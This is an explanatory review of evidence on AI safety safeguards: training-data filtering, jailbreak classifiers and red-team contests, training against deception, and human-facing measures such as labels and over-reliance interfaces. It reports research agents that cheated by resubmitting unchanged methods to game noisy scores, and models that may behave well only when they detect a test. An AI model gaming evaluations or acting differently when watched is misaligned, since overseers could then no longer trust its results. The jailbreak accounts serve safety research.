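An empty search shows that the team found no study. Whether it should also change anyone's opinion of the measure depends on how likely the silence would be if the measure worked and if it failed. Let $W$ mean that the measure works, $F$ that it fails, and $S$ that the search finds nothing. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(W\mid S)}{P(F\mid S)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(S\mid W)}{P(S\mid F)}$$

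If nobody has tested the measure, a search will find no study whether or not the measure works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the measure works don't change. Neither a filter's critics nor its developer can use the absence of studies as evidence about whether it works.

When companies publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, a missing study can be evidence that a safety measure failed. Suppose outsiders know that a company ran an accurate test of its filter, and that it publishes 80% of its favourable results and 20% of its unfavourable ones. The chance that it publishes nothing is then 20% if the filter works and 80% if it fails, so outsiders who started at even odds should lower their estimate that the filter works to 20%. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the company ran a test, they should lower it only to 40%. A company that announces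 a test and never reports the result therefore gives outsiders more reason to doubt its filter than a company that never mentioned a test.

How much outsiders can infer from a company's silence depends on why it withholds results. A developer might withhold all tests of its filters, good and bad, to avoid helping attackers, and its silence would then be no evidence about the results. But companies also have commercial reasons to withhold unfavourable findings, as Strauss and colleagues observed, and to the extent that they act on those reasons, silence is a mildly bad sign. Outsiders seldom know how much each reason contributes, so they should not rely heavily on this inference.

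When no study has tested a measure directly, evidence about a similar measure can still be informative. Schlosser's *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free* discusses the Rapid Prompting Method, in which a helper holds or controls a letter board while an autistic person spells out messages. Schlosser and colleagues reviewed the method in 2019 and found no eligible study. Reviews of an older technique, facilitated communication, had already shown that the helpers controlled the messages. Schlosser argues that this evidence, together with the harm of attributing to someone words that aren't theirs, justifies rejecting the newer method. Supporters reply that the two methods are fundamentally different, so the argument depends on whether both rely on the helper in the same way. The reason for doubt comes from the related studies, and the empty review only confirms that no direct test has removed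 it. The same reasoning applies to a new AI safeguard that closely resembles one attackers have already defeated, although it doesn't settle what to do until the new safeguard is tested.

### The chance that the search missed a study

A simple model can be used to estimate how likely an empty result is to be a false gap. In this model, the number of existing studies follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events, with a mean of 2. The search finds each study with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

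The chance that no study exists is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The number of studies the search finds is also Poisson, with a mean of $2\times0.7=1.4$, so the chance of finding none is $e^{-1.4}$, or about 25%. A search always finds none when none exist, which means that

$$P(\text{none exist}\mid\text{none found})=\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-1.4}}=e^{-0.6}\approx 0.55$$

This leaves a chance of $1-e^{-0.6}$, about 45%, that at least one study exists. The chance was 86% before the search, but a funder who treats the cell as empty would still be wrong almost half the time. If the search finds each study with probability 0.95, the chance that it has missed at least one falls to $1-e^{-0.1}$, about 10%.

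The general formula is $1-e^{-\lambda(1-p)}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of studies and $p$ is the probability of finding each one. It gives these chances that a study exists after a search has found none:

| Expected number of studies | Search finds 30% | Search finds 70% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 75% | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% | 22% |

The independence assumption is doubtful, because studies often share the feature that makes a search miss them. For example, all the tests of a measure might be in company reports that the search did not cover. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the search covers the right places and finds everything, and a 30% chance that it covers the wrong places and finds nothing. Each study still has a 70% chance of being found, but after an empty search the chance that at least one exists is 66% instead of 45%.

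The model also treats the expected number of studies as known. Suppose instead that the topic is equally likely to be one that nobody has studied or one with four studies on average. The overall mean is still 2. But a search that finds 70% of studies would rarely miss every study on the second kind of topic, so an empty result is strong evidence that nobody has studied the topic, and the chance that a study exists drops to 4%. Anyone interpreting an empty search therefore needs to know how active the field is as well as how good the search was.

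A team can estimate the second of these by testing its search on studies it already knows. It might collect 20 eligible studies from neighbouring cells and check how many the search returns. If it returns 14, the estimate of $p$ is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.88. Under the original model, the chance of a false gap would then be between 21% and 66%. The true chance may be higher, since well-known studies tend to be easier to find.

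### Why searches miss more in AI safety

Cochrane requires its authors to search as extensively as possible and lists the databases they must cover. One of them, CENTRAL, is a register of controlled trials. AI safety appears to have no comparable register, so a search has to start with general databases and search terms the authors choose.

A search built from one list of terms will miss studies that use different ones, and the terms for AI risks and safety measures are not settled. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), dozens of classifications of AI risks now exist. The largest recent one draws on 74 frameworks and lists equivalent concepts from different frameworks as separate entries. Terms for safety measures are no more consistent. Saeri and colleagues found that even "risk management", which all 13 of their documents mention, has no agreed boundaries. *When AI Fails, What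 Works?* (2026) has since added categories to their taxonomy after examining how organisations responded to real incidents.

Keyword searches also tend to miss preprints and reports, which is one reason Uuk and colleagues did not rely on one. For example, a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, may describe a comparison with and without a safeguard under a title that names only the model. Following references, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did, can recover some of these studies. No query will find a test that a company never published, so the team can only ask the company about it.

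Searching only some conferences can also miss relevant studies. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* searched selected conferences on human-computer interaction, responsible AI, and security and privacy for work on young people. It found little in the security venues and described this as a finding in itself. The result is evidence about those research communities, but it can't show that little work exists overall, because the search left out journals of psychology, education and medicine.

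The shortage of studies on measures that depend on people and organisations is probably largely real. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 93.8% relied on automated metrics. About 1% studied people (roughly 22 papers), 0.8% drew on deployed systems (17) and 0.4% audited a system (9), and even these may not have tested a safety measure. But 97.1% of the papers came from machine learning and language processing conferences and journals, while a trial of warning labels could just as well appear in a psychology or communication journal. A search limited to the machine learning literature is therefore likely to find few studies of such measures, both because few probably exist and because it could miss those published elsewhere.

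### What an empty search should report

*PRISMA-S* (2021), a reporting standard for literature searches, exists because authors often describe their searches poorly. Poor description does more damage when a search is empty, since the search is then the whole result. *EvalSafetyGap* follows that standard but makes its protocol, search record and screening documents available only on request. For a review with many studies this is an inconvenience, whereas readers of an empty one would have nothing to check. A useful report of an empty AI safety search would contain:

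- the measure, comparison, outcomes and study designs that the team agreed to accept, with the date of the protocol;
- every database, preprint server and company website searched, with the exact queries and dates, and the obvious sources left out;
- the number of records at each stage of screening;
- the known studies used to test the search, and how many of them it found;
- ongoing studies, and the companies and researchers the team asked for unpublished results, including those that did not reply;
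- every near miss, meaning a study that failed only one or two criteria, with the reason for its exclusion;
- any criteria the team changed after it began screening, which Cochrane (2026) also expects authors to describe;
- the word "empty" in the title or abstract, and a date for repeating the search.

Systematic reviews that include no studies, called empty reviews, are hard to find. Moreal and colleagues collected 15, and only five had titles indicating that they were empty. The researchers recommend explicit keywords and a public registry, which would also stop teams from repeating the same fruitless search.

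The studies that nearly qualified are often the most useful part of an empty review for a funder. In one of the nursing reviews, reviewers looked for a link between nurses' working conditions and severe complications in mothers. They read 159 papers and excluded them all because the papers measured other outcomes, such as the health of other patients. Researchers therefore already knew how to study working conditions, and a new project could concentrate on adding the missing outcome. Another review had only one candidate, a study of specialist teams that transport sick newborns, and that study was later withdrawn from publication. If the review hadn't explained this, a reader who came across the paper might think the reviewers had overlooked it.

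The same could be done for AI with evidence that Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose a team asked whether any safety measure reduces the money people lose to AI-assisted fraud, and found no qualifying study. Its list of near misses might include these entries:

| Near miss | Why it fails | What would bring it closer |
|---|---|---|
| A study of warning labels on AI-generated videos | It measured whether people recognised the videos, not what they lost | Recording whether participants fall for a simulated fraud |
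| Experiments on AI persuasion | They measured AI influence without testing a safety measure | Adding a group that uses the same AI system with a safeguard |
| Success rates of prompt injection against successive models | The models differ in more than their safeguards, and the outcome is not financial loss | Testing one model with and without a safeguard against simulated theft |

The entries give no effect sizes, so nobody can mistake them for an answer to the team's question.

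## Which technical safeguards have been tested against a control?

Controlled studies of technical safeguards have compared models with and without hazardous text in their training data, with and without filters on requests and answers, and with and without extra training against failures such as deception. The studies measured the models' outputs, but not what people did with them or what harm followed, so they fill only the first outcome column of an evidence map.

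### Filtering hazardous text out of the training data

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a detailed test of data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They also trained models of the same design on the same amount of text after removing documents about dual-use biology, which has medical uses but could also help someone make a weapon.

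Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler, two-stage filter passed those documents to a small classifier and kept the ones classified as harmless. On labelled test documents, the list flagged 98% of the papers on hazardous topics, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

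The outcome was the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format that didn't show the model the options side by side, and calculated the probability it assigned to each one.

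| Score | No filter | Strict filter | Two-stage filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Hazard-related biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the question format. With multiple choice, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points, and the strict filter cut that lead by 7.6 points. When the options were scored separately, the filter removed the whole lead. Separate scoring is probably the better measure of knowledge, since models can learn to answer multiple-choice questions using tricks that require no biology.

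O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of the two filters, and all four lowered the average of the two biology scores by 9 to 10 points. Luck in a single training run is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The estimates of side effects are less certain. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, one filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered model 47%. Removing biology papers probably didn't cause such a large improvement, so single runs may well differ by several points for other reasons. A small loss of general ability could therefore go unnoticed.

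The filtered models also did well against tampering, the main worry with open-weight models. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biology text, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards that developers add after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think the harder part for an attacker may be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

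A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. The team found that circuit breaking, training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, helped with this. Models with both safeguards did best overall across the attacks, but no combination withstood all of them. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data did not improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard test. An evidence map should include that failure too.

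O'Brien and colleagues cite a study that reached much the same conclusion with models of up to 500 million parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports separate experiments that removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the same reduction in hazardous knowledge, the models lost less useful knowledge, and the effect withstood attempts to retrain them. The method also worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because 6.9 billion parameters is small for a modern model.

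Larger models could still make filtering harder if they learn more from each document. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether such models need more extensive filtering. If they do, the 2% of hazardous papers that a keyword list misses would matter more. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking without damaging cyber defence, which relies on much of the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, warns in its review of safeguards that a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless material, and advises developers not to rely on filtering alone.

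The results also depend on what the filter is meant to remove. Two other teams filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to give the two uses of filtering separate rows on a map.

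### Filters on requests and answers

A developer can also put classifiers around a model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two, one for requests and one for answers. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of principles defining which kinds of content are allowed. It then had its model Claude generate many example prompts and answers based on those principles, and trained the classifiers on them.

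For the controlled test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers and to a version of Claude without them. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. They also refused more harmless requests in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but the increase of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant.

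With 10,000 prompts, chance would move either success rate by less than one percentage point. The choice of prompts is a bigger problem, because the test may have resembled the training, which would exaggerate the effect. Anthropic wrote some of the training examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and the test prompts were also synthetic and included many known attacks.

Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. In the first contest, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a later public demonstration, 339 people who had got an answer to at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged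 that one had found a universal jailbreak. Neither test had a control group attacking an unguarded model, so the results show how long the classifiers withstood attack but not how many hours of work they added.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared newer designs with the earlier one. Medical researchers would call the earlier design an active control because it is an existing treatment rather than no treatment. The first new design, the exchange classifier, checks each answer together with the request that produced it. The second screens everything with a classifier that uses little compute, then checks whatever looks suspicious with one that uses more. In the final design, the first check examines the guarded model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute.

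Paid attackers tried to break each design. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
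| Earlier classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final design | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computation is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in security is much less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the earlier and final designs were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the final design about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time, so the newer designs as a group are probably harder to break. Both calculations treat every attempt as independent, but one person may make thousands of related attempts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

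The groups also involved different models. The earlier classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two designs guarded Claude Opus 4 and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that security depends mainly on the classifiers. The questions and rewards also changed partway through. Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with considerable effort and automated tools, and the count of five doesn't include these.

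The measured reduction in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final design refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original system, based on a refusal rate of 0.05% against the 0.38% from 2025. In the newer paper, Anthropic's rebuilt version of the earlier classifiers refused 0.073% of real requests, and the final design refused about a third fewer than that. The two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

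### Training against deception and other failures

Developers also train models to behave better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this kind of training on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic. The researchers had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 design the training methods. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes and tried again after seeing the score.

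For each failure, the treated model was the trained copy and the control was the same model before training. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark $b$:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

For example, if a model tells the truth under pressure in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to perfect behaviour. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of one third but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score in mathematics,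 general knowledge or following instructions.

They then tested the best methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For all ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model. The improvement also held when they applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a third test, they used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to try to elicit bad behaviour from the models in conversation. The trained models did better for almost every failure and length of conversation.

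The improvements are impressively consistent, but may be modest in some cases. When Chen and colleagues compared complete versions of their set-up with versions that had parts removed, the complete ones closed only 23% and 29% of the gap for sycophancy, so most of the sycophancy remained.

Two of the ten failures come close to covert misbehaviour. The deception benchmarks test whether a model, when pressured, states something it otherwise treats as false. The power-seeking benchmarks test whether it takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage. Training reduced both, but the models had only 2 and 3 billion parameters, and worries about covert behaviour are mainly about much more capable systems. A model that has learned to be honest can also get the same score as one that has learned to hide its dishonesty from testers, so comparing trained and untrained copies may not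 show which of these the training produced.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with human ideas. They paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose 30 methods, covering seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the people submitted one idea without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

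Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the top score would typically be about 5 points too high. Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. The unseen benchmarks are the best protection against this bias, because a lucky score on the original benchmarks doesn't carry over to them.

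In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The model trained on its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% is weaker evidence than the results on the small models because the agent used the Petri score to choose among its attempts. In the main experiments, Petri was used only as a final test.

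### Why this part of the map fills quickly

Testing a safeguard on copies of a model avoids most of what makes trials slow. Researchers don't have to recruit anyone, nobody drops out, and they decide which copies get the safeguard. Public benchmarks often supply a ready-made outcome measure, and results may arrive the same day. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training on one processor. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run.

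Data filtering is more expensive to test against a control than the other safeguards, because it needs a second full training run. O'Brien and colleagues limited the cost by using a fairly small model and stopping training once the unfiltered version scored above 50% on the standard hazard test.

Cheap automated research will probably make the evidence gap map more uneven. Research agents need a score to optimize, so they can only work on failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks yet, and that others may appear only when an AI agent works on a task for days. Research agents could therefore add hundreds of studies to well-filled cells while the harder cells stay empty.

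### How far the results reach

All these outcomes are surrogates, and some are better than others. A person trying to make a weapon would need more from a model than answers to questions about viruses. Chen and colleagues also found that the method their agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalise, so a developer who trains for one test and reports an improvement on it has shown very little. Testing on something the researchers did not optimise for is inexpensive and should be routine. The setting would still be artificial, which is why Uuk and colleagues gave the top mark for external validity to none of the studies they rated.

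For filters, the harder problem is that attackers adapt. A success rate of 4.4% describes a fixed list of prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.044)^n$$

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 36% for ten attempts and 89% for fifty. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that blocks one version of an attack is likely to block similar ones, while a clever attacker learns from each failure. The calculation still shows that a filter's value depends on how many attempts the developer allows before suspending an account. A study could account for this by measuring the share of attackers who succeed before the developer stops them.

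Anthropic argues that two features of the public demonstration made it easier for attackers than real use. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in practice it could have updated them after a successful attack. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions, which is slower and more difficult. However, real attackers could have more than a week.

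Models that recognise tests are a bigger problem for some safeguards than for others. A separate classifier examines the text it is given, so its verdict does not depend on whether the guarded model detects a test. Filtering training data is also fairly safe from this problem, since a model can't reveal knowledge it never acquired, though a more capable model might hide knowledge that the filter missed. Results for training against deception or power seeking are the most exposed, because the training could teach a model to behave well only when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test, which is a sensible precaution if their measure of recognition works.

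Developers also do much of the testing of their own safeguards. Anthropic designed its classifiers, chose the questions, paid the attackers and decided which successes counted. Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper works there. The company has published unfavorable results, including the universal jailbreak, and it had outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, attack versions of the system. But outsiders can't repeat its central comparison without access to the model with its classifiers switched off. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone with enough computing power can check the results. Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks.

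Automation can also leave a model grading its own work. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for rule-breaking and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. If the model has a blind spot, it may affect all three steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Fixed benchmarks reduce this danger because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work, but they can't reveal their own errors.

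### Reporting results with and without the safeguard

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI position paper by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), calls for companies to publish two sets of results, showing what a model can do before they add safeguards and what it does afterwards. A score for the finished product alone can't show whether a safeguard works.

Two models might each answer 8 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, the first because its safeguards block 72 of the 80 it could answer, and the second because it can answer only those 8, even with no safeguards. Tests of the finished products would give both the same score. But if someone stole the models and removed the safeguards, the first would answer 80 questions and the second still 8. The companies therefore need different precautions, which only the results without safeguards reveal. Publishing only the score of 80 would be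 just as misleading, because it shows a hazard without any evidence that the company has dealt with it.

Bowen and colleagues tested four models that newer ones have since replaced. They asked each model chemistry questions that were related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger its safeguards, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the chemistry right. Compliance rates alone make o1 and Gemini look equally safe, but o1 would be more useful to a criminal who got past its refusals.

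The exercise is not a controlled comparison, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards and used the mild questions as a substitute. The two sets also measured different things, one knowledge and the other willingness. A controlled test would put the same dangerous requests to the same model with its safeguards on and off, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

In 2025 Bowen and colleagues found that few companies reported enough to compare a model's results with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had reported the capabilities of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but no results with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, but none for a version that rarely refused. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

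One reasonable objection to publishing everything is that a detailed account of what a model can do without safeguards would help criminals choose which model to attack. Companies can limit this risk by publishing only whether a model crossed a threshold set in advance, which Bowen and colleagues accept as a minimum. But a threshold result doesn't show how much a safeguard achieved. They therefore also recommend that government institutes test the models without safeguards, under strict security, so that someone other than the developer can measure the difference.

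## Which safeguards that depend on people have been tested in trials?

Randomised trials have tested both labels on AI-generated text and interfaces that make people think before they accept AI advice. In a large recent trial, labels did not measurably reduce the text's influence. The interfaces have worked better, although users tend to dislike them. But the best-known recent trials with people are studies of hazards, not safeguards.

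### Labels on AI-generated text

One hope behind laws that require labels on AI-generated content, such as the EU's AI Act, is that readers will think more critically about that content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were randomly assigned to see the message with a note that an expert AI model had written it, a note that a human policy expert had written it, or no note. The text was otherwise identical.

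The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even if the true difference were −1.73 points, the label would remove less than a fifth of the messages' effect. Support did not differ significantly between the AI label and the human label. The AI label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

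Of the readers who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, so they did not simply overlook it. If the study had measured only whether people noticed and believed the label, the label would have seemed to work. The trial of warning labels on AI-generated videos measured only recognition, so it can't show whether those labels had any other effect.

The result may not hold for every label or text. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm views on, corrected factual errors in the messages and called the AI an expert. A plainer label on false or emotional text could work differently. That would also be a better test, because nobody benefits if a label makes readers dismiss accurate information. Older participants responded 3.13 points less to the AI label than to the human one, but age was one of five characteristics the team examined, so this finding needs a separate trial.

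*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes mixed results from earlier experiments on telling people that a message came from AI. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. In another, people considered the AI source less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people's opinion of a message poorly predicts whether it changes their minds.

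General warnings may work no better than labels. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail".

### Interfaces that discourage over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists many interface changes that might reduce it, such as requiring an extra click at an important decision or removing typing indicators that make a chatbot seem human.

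Cognitive forcing functions have some of the better evidence. These are steps that interrupt a quick judgement, such as a checklist or a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested them with AI advice in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the forcing functions in that study reduced over-reliance more than an interface that only explained the advice. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings would probably reject them.

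The evidence on explanations is less consistent. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that explanations can make people accept more advice, right or wrong, without improving the decisions people and AI make together. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand. Both results make sense if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In that case, an explanation helps when it makes errors quick to spot, and otherwise mainly reassures people.

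Less reliance on AI is not always an improvement. Suppose an AI system gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases and a user accepts all of it. A warning then makes the user ignore the advice in 30 randomly chosen cases and decide alone, with a 50% chance of being right. On average, the user now accepts 14 wrong suggestions instead of 20, a 30% fall in over-reliance, but correct decisions also fall from 80 to 71 (56 with the advice and 15 without). A trial therefore needs to report how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. This matters for findings such as that of *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), whose title refers to reliance in general, not only to reliance on bad advice.

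Questionnaires about trust can't replace these counts. *Is That Clear?* notes that people's reliance can change while the trust they report stays the same. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out that most trials used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer. The trials' results may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report, where the error can be one sentence among fifty.

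In the preregistered experiment *Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026), participants practised fractions and then took a test without AI. During practice, one group had no AI, one had an AI assistant, and three had the assistant plus feedback on their own thinking, a reward, or both. Comparing the first two groups shows how the assistant affects learning, and comparing the assistant alone with the assistant plus feedback shows what the safeguard adds. The feedback reduced how much of the work participants handed to the assistant.

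### People who check AI answers

Some people are employed to approve AI answers before use or to rate them for training models. Aids that help ordinary users might help these overseers too. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answer help them recognise flawed claims.

To test such an aid on overseers, researchers need answers that contain known errors. A study described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers while 77 people used it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task. The study compared users rather than aids, but a randomised trial could use planted errors to count how many mistakes overseers catch, and how many correct answers they wrongly reject, with and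 without an aid.

Another approach is to correct people after an AI system has misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In their first experiment, with 1,092 people, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards then argued for or against the theory. When it argued in favour, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below its starting level.

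This result is encouraging, but it only compares belief before and after the correction. Everyone the AI had encouraged to believe a theory received the correction, so the experiment doesn't show how far belief would have fallen without it. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because they had just learned what the researchers considered true. Outside an experiment, nobody knows who needs the correction.

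### Safeguards in mental health chatbots

Mental health chatbots have many safeguards, but studies rarely test each one separately. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues screened 1,899 records and found 21 studies of purpose-built chatbots from 11 countries (*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, 2026). Developers had fine-tuned 12 of the chatbots on selected material such as therapy transcripts, and nine studies described prompts that limited what the chatbot would discuss. Some chatbots had filters for signs of suicide risk, and in a few studies clinicians or moderators monitored the conversations.

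The review includes randomised trials, but a trial that compares chatbot users with people on a waiting list tests the chatbot as a whole. If the users recover faster, the trial can't show whether the crisis filter protected anyone. Developers of the Limbic chatbot came closer to testing a safeguard. Clinicians rated the system higher when it had an extra layer that detects users' emotional states and supports safe conversation, but their ratings covered its performance and its rapport with users, not harm.

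Most of the studies could not have measured harm reliably. Only two formally monitored adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. In one of the two, clinicians supervised every response from a chatbot called Therabot and stepped in 13 times, for example to correct inappropriate medical advice. That count does not show how many users would have followed the advice if it had not been corrected.

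Five studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which was a sensible way to protect them but left out the people for whom crisis safeguards matter most. Researchers could test a crisis filter without putting patients at risk by sending simulated suicidal messages to a chatbot with and without the filter. Another chatbot, HopeBot, failed to respond properly when tested with such messages.

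Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection seemed consistently safer than simpler ones. They may well be right, but the chatbots also differed in their models, users and monitoring. Closer monitoring finds more errors, so a closely monitored chatbot can appear less safe than an unmonitored one.

### The novice biology trial

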